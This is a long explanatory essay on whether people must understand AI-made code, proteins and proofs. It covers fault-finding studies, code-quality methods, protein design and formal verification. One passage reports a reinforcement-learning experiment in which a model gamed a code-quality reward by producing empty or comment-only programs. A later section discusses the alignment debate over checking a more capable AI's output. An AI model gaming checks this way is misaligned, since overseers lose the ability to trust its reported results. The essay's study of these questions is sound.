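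| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching | Share of marked faults that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Participants took an average of 14 and a half minutes to produce a program with AI and nearly 25 minutes without it. The AI saved them about ten minutes, and they later lost half a minute of that searching for faults. But they missed 20 percent of the faults in AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5 percent in their own, and a single missed fault can easily waste more than ten minutes.

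The experiment partly measured memory. Participants said they found 59 percent of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, but only 34 percent of those in the AI-assisted code. The advantage of having written the code may therefore shrink as people forget it. Participants who kept more of the assistant's lines and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault.

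Users do less of the work with a coding agent than with a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent met more of the requirements but then scored lower on questions about their own code.

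The gap between students who had the agent and those who did not depended on the question. When asked to pick their own code from two equivalent pieces, students with the agent were right 59 percent of the time, not much better than guessing, while the others were right 96 percent of the time. On questions about the purpose of a piece of code, the scores were 63 and 86 percent. The scores were almost equal, at 74 and 75 percent, when students had to predict how a given change would affect the game. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what an engineer needs than recognizing code, but Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

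The students then had 20 minutes to add new features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. According to a statistical model, this was because two effects nearly cancelled out. Starting from a better program raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and understanding it less well lowered them by about 20.

Professional developers may keep more control over coding agents than students do. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years of experience. The developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and did not use them for complex tasks or core business logic, but they did not always read the code.

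### Better code for the same amount of computing

Kadam, an engineer at the software company Cerby, reviewed 628 studies of methods for making AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one the method was meant to improve. A method for making code more secure, for example, might make it harder to read without anyone noticing.

Many comparisons were also unfair. A method that has the model criticize and revise its work may call the model four times, while the baseline calls it once. Kadam therefore compared nine methods with a simple alternative that used the same number of calls. The alternative has three steps:

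1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. The programs that fail the example tests in the task description drop out.
3. Static analysers check the rest, and the one with the fewest and least serious warnings wins.

These are some of the results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Every method except the first had a budget of four calls.

| Method | Warnings per 1,000 lines | AI judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ problems solved | Newer contest problems solved |
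|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Best of four, with an instruction about quality | 24.7 | 4.03 | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Self-criticism and revision | 24.6 | 4.21 | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Revision in response to warnings | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

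Picking the best of four programs leaves fewer warnings and earns a higher rating than self-criticism, although self-criticism looks useful when compared with generating a single program. The pattern was similar on the other three models. With a single call, adding an instruction to write good code increased the number of warnings on all four models. In a separate comparison of 66 published methods, only one beat sampling and ranking on its main measure by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about two such wins.

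Choosing the program with the fewest warnings out of four did not reduce correctness on any test by more than the margin of error. It also did not reduce the efficiency score that Kadam trusts most, which counts processor instructions, though two scores based on running time fell on one model. The main drawback was that it took four calls to the model instead of one. Generating more than four programs reduced the warnings further, but on two models it also lowered correctness on HumanEval+, because a program can pass the example tests and still be incorrect.

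Revising code in response to warnings seems to lower scores more. It reduced Gemma's score on HumanEval+, an older set of short problems, by 9.94 percentage points, even though the procedure kept a revision only if the example tests still passed. The loss did not recur on problems from programming contests held after July 1, 2026. Kadam suggests that the model may have seen the older problems during training, so revising a memorized solution could only make it worse. Alternatively, the score may have had more room to fall than to rise because the model already solved 96 percent of the problems.

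The contest results are too imprecise to rule out a loss of less than about six points. On DeepSWE, a set of long tasks in real software projects, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 75.2 percent of tasks in a single attempt and 66.2 percent when it revised its work in response to warnings. It is therefore too early to conclude that clean-up loops are harmless on new problems.

### Why fewer warnings need not mean clearer code

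A static analyser can count long functions, deeply nested conditions and unused variables, but it usually cannot check whether a name is accurate. A function called "is_weekend" that returns true for Mondays may satisfy every style rule and still mislead readers. An analyser also cannot assess whether the code is divided into parts that make sense for the problem.

Research that Kadam reviews supports this doubt. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of functions, each with one written by a person and one by an AI, researchers learned little from complexity measures once they controlled for the functions' size. A newer measure, cognitive complexity, gives extra weight to nested code. It correlated with how long people took to understand code and how understandable they found it, but the results were mixed for whether they understood it correctly.

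Kadam's own data contain the best argument for analysers. Kadam rated 440 of the programs for readability and maintainability, and those with fewer warnings tended to get better ratings (rank correlation −0.81). These ratings are opinions, since nobody tested what a reader could do with the programs. The relationship also weakened when a method targeted the warnings directly. On Gemma, revising code in response to warnings left about half as many warnings as the best-of-four method, but the AI judge rated the revised code lower, as it did on all four models. Human raters saw no clear improvement either.

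Training can widen this gap. Kadam describes an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for code quality. The model learned to produce programs that were empty or contained only comments, so an analyser found no faults in them. An effectively empty program can also get a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula that combines a program's length, its branching and the number of symbols it uses. In Kadam's training runs, a program earned a reward only if it passed its tests and had no warnings, and the models did not learn to produce empty programs.

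A more direct test of maintainability is to change the requirements and see whether someone can adapt the program. *MaintainCoder* (2025) describes such a test, which uses four kinds of change and records whether the adapted program works and how much of the code had to change. In Kadam's account of the results, programs written by teams of AI agents scored well on the Maintainability Index but became less reliable after the requirements changed. However, a language model adapts the programs, so the test measures how maintainable the code is for an AI. A version for people would need programmers and a time limit, which would make it far more expensive to run thousands of times during training.

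### Adjusting code to its readers

Readers also want different things from code. Gao, He and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* that beginners may want more comments, while experienced programmers may prefer concise names and simple logic. In their example, a program revised to satisfy three users still does not satisfy a fourth.

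Their method adjusts the model while it writes code. They compare the model's internal activity on examples with good and bad comments, names and branching. From the differences, they calculate one direction for each quality, choosing directions that interfere with one another as little as possible. Adding a direction to the model's internal activity makes its code more readable in that respect. A few dozen examples are enough, and a user could change the strength of each adjustment without retraining the model.

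Stronger adjustments can make the code less correct. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work on other behaviours, in which the benefit grew in proportion to the strength of the adjustment but the harm to performance on ordinary tasks grew with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength would then double the benefit and quadruple the harm, so a light adjustment gives the most benefit relative to the harm.

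It is less clear that the three qualities are the right ones. Among the students who used an agent in the web game experiment, those whose code had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments understood it better. This is only a correlation among 27 people, and some students said comments had helped them. One said the comments showed where to add features, but that understanding everything was still much harder without having reviewed the code. A system that rewards comments could make code easier to navigate without helping people understand it better.

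The experiments also suggest ways to help users understand code without changing it. In the fault-finding study, seven participants said they ask for smaller pieces of code, and six said they spend extra time studying what the AI produced. Balepur and colleagues propose that when a user pastes in a copied task description, the agent could ask them to review the code and restate the request in technical terms. They have not yet tested this, and users who value the agent for its speed might switch to another one.

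### Whether people still need to read the code

Lopopolo makes an economic argument for leaving code unread. When agents produce far more than people can review, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The experiments give this some support. Developers who took over AI-assisted code in late 2024 were no slower, and the extra half minute of searching is small compared with the ten minutes saved.

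Critics reply that unread code creates a "cognitive debt", the gap between what people understand about a system and what they will need to understand to work on it. The term extends a metaphor by the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to borrowing money. Cognitive debt can build up unnoticed because the program works and its tests pass.

The last row of the fault-finding table is the most relevant to a product like OpenAI's. If nobody has read a part of the code, it is unfamiliar to every engineer who opens it, and participants missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code. Engineers at large companies often work on code they have never seen, but they can usually ask the person who wrote it. The OpenAI team partly makes up for having no such person to ask by storing plans and design decisions alongside the code. Codex can also explain the code on request,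 but a fluent explanation may teach its reader very little, as the experiment with circuit faults found.

Bad code also causes problems for agents. The Friday clean-ups were necessary because Codex copied its own poor solutions, and Lopopolo recommends reducing technical debt continuously, in small amounts. Both sides therefore agree that disorderly code is harmful, but they disagree about whether people need to understand well-ordered code. The answer depends largely on how often problems arise that agents cannot fix.

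Six participants in the fault-finding study said they had repeatedly given the AI the error message from its failed code and received another version that failed. They were left without a working program or a better understanding of the problem. When Codex gets stuck, Lopopolo's team looks for a missing tool or document and has Codex add it. Engineers can do this only if they understand the system well enough to recognize what is missing.

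Other faults never produce an error message. On SusVibes, a benchmark of security-sensitive tasks in real projects, Kadam found that the leading models wrote working but insecure code in about four out of ten cases. Most of these weaknesses would not show up in ordinary use, so finding them requires reading the code, running a dedicated security test or attempting a formal proof.

A team could measure its own cognitive debt with the method from the fault-finding study. It would plant faults in a copy of the code, both in parts that engineers had reviewed and in parts that only agents had read, and compare how many the engineers found in each in an hour. Repeating the test every few months would show whether rules written to keep code readable for agents also keep it readable for people.

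## Designed proteins

Biologists can read much less from a protein than programmers can from unfamiliar code, where they can at least see what each line does. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, often hundreds of them. As the chain folds, some stretches coil into helices, others lie side by side as strands and form a sheet, and short loops connect them. The resulting shape determines what the protein can do, such as attach to a virus or speed up a chemical reaction.

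To understand a designed protein, someone would have to know why its sequence folds into its shape and why that shape does its job. They could then predict which amino acid changes would be harmless and which would ruin the protein.

Biologists rarely understand natural proteins this well. *Principles for designing ideal protein structures* (Koga, Tatsumi-Koga and colleagues, 2012) explains that natural proteins contain features that work against folding, such as kinked helices, strained loops and buried water-attracting groups. Some of these features help the protein do its job and others are accidents of evolution, so it is hard to tell which parts of a sequence produce the fold. The fair comparison for an AI-designed protein is therefore a protein that people designed by earlier methods.

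### Folding rules that people can state

Koga and colleagues tried to build proteins without such flaws. Their rules link the lengths of strands, helices and loops to how neighboring pieces pack together. For example, if a loop of three amino acids joins a strand to the next helix, the helix tends to pack on the side of the sheet that the strand's last side chain points toward, while a loop of two tends to put it on the other side. The team chose lengths that all favored the same overall shape. Rosetta, a program that estimates the energy of a folded protein, then built the backbone (the chain without its side chains) and found sequences to suit it.

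A designer who knows these rules can explain why a helix lies where it does and predict what a shorter loop would do. The rules do not explain the choice of each amino acid, because Rosetta picks those by comparing the energies of many alternatives. Some rules summarize patterns in natural proteins and are not derived from physics. Murata, Imakawa and colleagues (2021), in *The register shift rules for βαβ-motifs for de novo protein design*, found theirs by searching a database of natural structures. Under one of their rules, two strands joined by a helix cannot be shifted relative to each other in one direction.

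The 2012 team designed proteins with five different folds. Blopig's *Journal club* gives their success rate as 10 to 40 percent, depending on the fold.

The rules were most useful when designs failed. *Role of backbone strain in de novo design* describes an attempt to extend them to larger proteins, with five or six strands. One design folded as intended, but in two others the strands lined up in the wrong order. The researchers compared the intended shapes with the real ones and concluded that the intended shapes put more strain on the backbone. They changed their design method to account for this strain, and later designs folded with the strands in the right order. The researchers found the fault by testing, but they needed to explain it to find a fix that also worked for new designs.

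### Backbones made from noise

In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) replaced the rules with a neural network. They took known protein structures, moved and rotated the amino acids at random in up to 200 steps, and trained the network to recover the original structures. To design a protein, RFdiffusion starts with amino acids in random positions. The network predicts a finished structure, and the program moves each amino acid part of the way there and adds a little noise. It repeats this cycle until it has a plausible backbone.

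A second network, ProteinMPNN, then generates sequences, typically eight for each backbone. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) introduced this network, which uses patterns from known proteins to match sequences to local structure, without calculating energies. Finally, the program AlphaFold2 predicts each design's structure from its sequence, and researchers discard designs whose predicted structure does not match the intended one.

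Neither design network produces an explanation for its output. People still know a good deal about the resulting protein, because they often specify the part that performs its function. In one experiment, Watson and colleagues arranged four copies of the amino acid histidine in a square, which suits a nickel atom, and used RFdiffusion to design proteins around them. Of the 36 designs they tested for binding, 18 bound nickel. The team then replaced the histidines with alanine, an amino acid that cannot bind the metal. Binding disappeared or fell notably in all 17 altered proteins they could make. The team could therefore give a tested explanation of why the designs bound nickel, but they had no comparable explanation of why the rest of each sequence folds into the right structure.

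### Success rates since 2012

Most laboratory comparisons use binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, because many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent bound. The group's earlier method, based on Rosetta, required thousands of designs per target and succeeded about a hundredth as often.

| Designs | Counted as a success | Success rate |
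|---|---|---|
| Folding rules (2012) | Intended fold | 10–40% |
| RFdiffusion (2023) | Binding | 19% |
| Claude, running specialist models (August 2026) | Binding | 27% |
| GPT-6.2, with specialist models for sequences and filtering (November 2026) | Binding | 10.9% |
| Proteina-Complexa (2026) | Binding | up to 63.5% |

The 2012 rate measures folding, not binding, so it cannot be compared with the others. Even the binding rates depend heavily on the target. Of the 35 successful GPT-6.2 binders, 18 attached to one target, IL-17A, and only one to the hardest of the five, TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The highest rate comes from NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa*, a campaign with 133 targets and more than a million candidates.

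Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Claude chose the binding site on each target, ran open-source design programs and ranked the results. Outside laboratories made 1,320 of the proteins, and 354 bound to their targets. Anthropic reports successes for 14 of 15 targets and a 49 percent success rate among the designs Claude ranked first. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* that 40 percent of Claude's designs for a target called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7 percent of human competition entries.

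People had also written down a great deal of know-how for this campaign. Claude followed a protocol of about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that covers which programs to use, which scores to trust and how designs tend to fail. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, considers it perhaps the most interesting part of the release. Unlike Koga's rules, which are about proteins, the protocol is about the tools that design them, so someone could master all of it and still be unable to say why a particular chain folds.

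GPT-6.2 comes closer to producing reasons for its designs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design with reasoning and code. For the target IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the designed protein might interact with the target, then wrote a program to search for shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). A biologist could test such a proposal by altering the amino acids involved, as Watson's team did with the histidines. But specialist models supplied the final sequences for the laboratory test, so the written reasoning does not explain every choice in the finished protein.

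Other developers are moving away from readable reasoning. *RFD4-Proteina*, released by the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA in October 2026, repeatedly refines a design inside a learned numerical space that covers proteins, sugars, DNA and RNA. The developers call this "latent reasoning", but it leaves no written argument for a biologist to check.

### Estimating the price

Watson and colleagues credit RFdiffusion with about a tenfold improvement in success rate over the Rosetta-based method, and the AlphaFold2 filter with another tenfold. They estimate that the older method with the same filter would have succeeded with between 0 and 5.5 percent of designs, depending on the target, or about 2.6 percent on average. Compared with RFdiffusion's 19 percent, that is a relative loss of roughly 86 percent.

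The older method's designs are easier to discuss because it started from a fixed collection of protein shapes and calculated physical energies, but the team did not test whether anyone could predict or modify them better. The difference in success rates therefore should not be treated as the effect of requiring comprehensible designs. It also measures how often each method succeeds, not how good its best design is. A laboratory that needs one binder would need to test about 39 designs on average with the older method, instead of about 5 with the newer one, and might end up with one that works equally well. For the influenza target, where the older method's estimated success rate is zero, it might find none.

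A better comparison would use the same targets, filter and number of laboratory tests for two groups of designs, one unrestricted and one built to stated folding rules. Biologists would also have to predict the effect of mutations in both groups, to confirm that the rule-based designs are easier to understand. None of the studies described here does this. Watson and colleagues came close, since they designed binders with and without specifying a fold in advance, but the 19 percent they report covers both kinds.

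Restricting designs to simple shapes might have very little downside. *De novo and scaffold-based design of GDF15 binders* describes 1,728 backbones that RFdiffusion generated to bind GDF15, a protein targeted to treat wasting in cancer patients. Every backbone was a bundle of one to five helices, and most had two or three. A rule that allowed only helical bundles would have excluded none of them. Simplicity also doesn't seem to reduce stability, because both the rule-based proteins and several RFdiffusion designs withstood high temperatures.

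Requiring understandable designs is more likely to limit what proteins can do. If some of the irregular features in natural proteins help them work, designers who insist on regular ones may have to give up some functions, perhaps including those of certain enzymes. A protein with a simple shape can also have a sequence that nobody can explain. For example, someone who can sketch a three-helix bundle from memory may not know which of its 60 or 70 amino acids hold it together.

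### Looking for reasons inside the networks

Some researchers try to recover an explanation from the networks themselves. They work mainly with protein language models, which train on large collections of sequences much as chatbots train on text. Such a model represents each amino acid in a protein by a long list of numbers, x, and a single number may reflect several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder translates the list into a longer one, h, in which nearly all entries are zero. As *PairSAE* (2026) explains, it does this with two formulas:

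h = σ(Ex + b₁)

x̂ = Dh + b₂

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ is close to the original x. The function σ removes negative values, and another constraint keeps most entries of h at zero. This makes each nonzero entry, or feature, more likely to match something a biologist would recognize.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder that turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for each amino acid. GPT-5 labelled every feature, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules attach and 1,189 for catalysis. A label might still be wrong or too vague to help, so biologists would have to check it against experiments. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) also cites work showing that autoencoders trained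 on the same data learn different features, so two teams could arrive at different explanations of the same protein.

Researchers have also used features to change a model's output. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a team that found a feature associated with water-repelling amino acids, increased its value, and passed the altered numbers to a structure prediction program. This shows that the feature influences the prediction, but the team would have to make the altered protein and measure it to show that the feature explains a protein. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) comes closer to practical use by applying features to design when only a few measured examples are available. Even if a protein designed this way works better, the feature may only be correlated with the cause of the improvement.

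The clearest corrections rely on older kinds of explanation. One is the repair of the swapped strands. *Redesign of energetically frustrated regions rescues function in defective T4 clamp loaders* reports a recent example. Clamp loaders are molecular machines that help copy DNA, and T4 is a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers identified regions where the protein's own contacts reduce its stability, then used ProteinMPNN to write new sequences for blocks of about ten amino acids in those regions. Some of these sequences restored function to defective clamp loaders. The researchers used an explanation to decide where to intervene, but left the choice of amino acids to a network whose output includes no reasons.

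### What laboratory tests cover

Designers cannot rely on computer scores alone, because a search can raise a score without improving the design. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, a program repeatedly altered sequences to raise AlphaFold2's confidence in the predicted structure. The team made 150 of the highly rated designs in bacteria, and almost none produced useful amounts of soluble protein. The researchers suspected that the search had found sequences that scored well because of weaknesses in AlphaFold2. They kept the backbones and had ProteinMPNN write new sequences, which required far fewer rounds of scoring and so reduced the chance of repeating the problem.

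Laboratory tests are harder to fool in this way and are now routine. In Claude's campaign, cells produced 95 percent of the designs, according to figures quoted in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026). Researchers can then measure how strongly each protein binds and determine the structure of the most promising ones. The structure of one of Watson's influenza binders differed from the design by an average of 0.63 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. Results also carry over between batches much better than they did between chips for Thompson's evolved circuit, because molecules with the same sequence are chemically identical, whereas chips of the same model vary.

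These tests cover a narrow set of conditions. A binding test usually involves one purified target, but a drug in the body encounters thousands of other proteins and might attach to some of them. Watson and colleagues checked that six IL-7Rα binders compete with a known binder for the same site, and acknowledge that specificity across all the body's proteins needs further work. According to oaoage, the GPT-6.2 binders have yet to be tested for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

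A design that succeeds in one setting may also fail in another. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* examines designed binders for receptors that engineers add to immune cells so the cells attack cancer. The designs passed the usual computer filters for binding, but how well they worked in the receptors depended on other features of their sequence and structure. Knowing those features could help designers discard poor candidates before testing them in cells.

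Understanding the binding site could also help toxicologists decide which other human proteins to test, since they could look for ones with similar surfaces. It would help less in predicting whether a patient's immune system will attack the new protein or how quickly the body will break it down, because both depend on much more than the binding site. Answering those questions requires studies in animals and people, and even these can miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, about nine in ten trials of 1,000 patients will have no cases.

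## Whether tests or proofs can stand in for understanding

Biologists can use proteins they cannot explain because laboratories can test them, and mathematicians can rely on the Riemann proof because computers have checked it. In both cases, checking the protein or proof takes far less effort than understanding it. Alignment researchers disagree about how often checking is this much easier, which matters to them because they expect AI systems to propose plans and designs that no person could have produced.

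### The dispute over checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people can't rely on checking an AI's answers when they most need to. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he considers asking a far more capable AI how to make the world safe and checking its answer before acting on it. The AI would be useful because it knows things people don't and considers options they would miss. For the same reasons, people could not work out everything its answer would lead to. He concludes that any answer people could fully check would be too weak to solve the problem.

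Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this is probably wrong and that Yudkowsky is too confident of it. He argued that in practically every field of research and development, people find it much easier to check a solution than to come up with one. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team years to build. People can quickly see whether it works, but it takes them longer to find out whether strangers can read private messages on it.

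John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, answers in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this impression comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One commenter replied that a customer need not accept every possible program, but can ask for one that obviously stops and send back any that is unclear. Checking then remains possible because the design must be comprehensible, but the customer may have to accept a lower score. Websites make a similar choice when they let visitors format comments with a few simple codes instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece of HTML is harmless.

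Another option is to ask for evidence along with the answer. Someone who wants to know whether 8,633 is the product of two primes has to search for the factors. If they are given 89 and 97, they only have to multiply them and check that each is prime. Formal proofs provide this kind of evidence for programs.

The two sides also disagree about hidden faults. The commenter who defended easy checking looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Opponents replied that confirming a fault is much easier than confirming that there are none, especially if an adversary has looked for faults that the checker will miss. They added that the lack of known examples proves little, since people would not notice a trick that worked. In software, a demonstration can settle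 some of these arguments, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can show it by breaking in.

How reliable checking must be depends on how many missed faults people can tolerate. The defender of easy checking needs only a reasonable chance of catching bad work, provided people can correct the mistakes that get through. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people carry out the plan once, and a single missed flaw could be fatal. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes from how easy each thinks checking is.

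### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an artifact fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

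A failure rate of up to one in a thousand may be good enough for an antenna that can resend a message, but a scheduler that makes a million decisions a day could still make up to a thousand bad ones. Showing that the rate is lower takes many more trials. To show that a drug's side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no cases. A limit of one in a billion requires three billion clean trials, which would take about 475 years on one chip at the five seconds Thompson needed for each of his circuits.

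The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly at its usual temperature and failed when he heated it. Attackers make this problem worse because they choose the conditions. A program might take a 64-bit number as input and fail on exactly one of the 2^64 possible values. Three billion random tests would have about a 1 in 6 billion chance of finding that value, but an attacker who knows it could trigger the fault every time.

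Even a test with the right input can miss a failure if nobody has specified what counts as one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how software should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that applies a discount twice will not crash, so it will pass a test that checks only for crashes.

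The calculation assumes that the trials played no part in choosing the design. This is false when a search tests many designs and keeps one that passes. A design with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. If a search tries 100 such designs, each with its own 3,000 trials, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is more than 99 percent.

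Reusing the same test cases is worse still, because the search can adapt to them. Krenn's program adapted by placing narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. Engineers can avoid the problem by holding back some test cases until the search has finished, as Google did when it tested its scheduling rule on recent workloads. If the design fails and the search resumes, they need new test cases for the next design.

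### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A proof can cover every input, including any that an attacker would choose. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would therefore prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the AI has to try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that this can work for existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if any crash it.

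The team turned the expected results of the fuzz tests into formal statements about the compiled programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these statements cover any input under 64 megabytes and require the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed them. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could cover only a tiny share.

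Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The libraries had passed many more tests than most software receives, so these bugs are good evidence that extensive testing can miss serious faults.

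The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests pass data into a library, so other parts of the libraries may still crash. The proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time, contains all the code it needs, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor without hardware faults. Most servers use other processors, usually x86. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof that covers one x86 program from start to finish, and says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

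Both projects prove properties of the compiled program instead of the source code, so a compiler fault cannot invalidate the result and the program does not need a readable form. The proofs are far too long to read. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Work of this kind used to take specialists years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code. Anthropic says its own project, which covered 123 libraries, took a few weeks. Even if all 15 authors had worked on it full-time for four weeks, the total would be little more than one person-year.

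The comparison overstates the newer project's achievement, however, because the seL4 team proved much more about each line of code. They showed that the kernel does what its specification describes. Most of Claude's proofs only rule out crashes and similar failures, so a library could always return the wrong answer and still satisfy them. Claude did prove a stronger result for zlib, a compression method. According to OpenNET, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. For some other targets, Anthropic has published only the specification, because Claude could not complete the proof.

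### Who can read the specification

When a program is proved to meet its specification, people need to understand the specification instead of the program. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might be that the numbers in the output are in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With both conditions, people don't need to understand the sorting method, but someone still has to notice if a condition is missing.

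Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and models becomes the main difficulty. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate one of the company's software tools into Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but say it does not establish that the code is correct. If the AI writes the specification and the model of the code as well as the proof, it may get the program's purpose wrong and then prove that the program fits that mistaken purpose. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in specifications remaining a job for experts, but the sorting example shows that the problem is real.

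The no-crash property largely avoids this problem because it is nearly the same for every library, so an engineer can learn it once and apply it 123 times. It relies on much longer descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and a mistake in those could invalidate many proofs at once. But many people can check the same descriptions, which would be impractical with a separate specification for each program.

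Tests can help people check a specification they cannot read in full. Claude also wrote a program that runs part of the Python language, and proved that it follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. No proof is available that the description matches standard Python, so the team tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both standard Python and the new program. OpenNET reports that 99.95 percent gave the same result on both. The remaining 850 or so were all known special cases. The tests show little about kinds of program that the random generator rarely produces.

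*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits an objection that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised in the 1970s. They argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs of programs. Modern checkers can verify a proof that nobody reads, but they take the specification as given, so the objection still applies to specifications. Gavran thinks AI agents increase the need for other ways of ensuring correctness, because the agents leave "a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write.

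For many artifacts, nobody can write a complete specification. Programmers can specify that a photo app must not lose pictures, but not that people will find it pleasant to use. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at, so formal verification will not cover some systems. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about proofs in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but does not automatically trust a system called "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the term.

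A team could also use the planted-fault test for code on its specifications, removing a condition or weakening a limit in some of them to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers miss most of these faults, a proof mainly shows that the program meets a specification nobody has really checked.

### An AI that reads the artifact

When an artifact has no usable specification and tests cover too little, people can ask an AI to read it for them. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not good at finding every bug in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a language model points to it.

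Results from security research support this. Anthropic had its model Mythos Preview search open-source software for weaknesses, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Experts, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were of high or critical severity. The model's severity ratings were therefore often too high, but it seldom reported a weakness that didn't exist. AI can also look for faults that automated tools miss. When Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest worked best.

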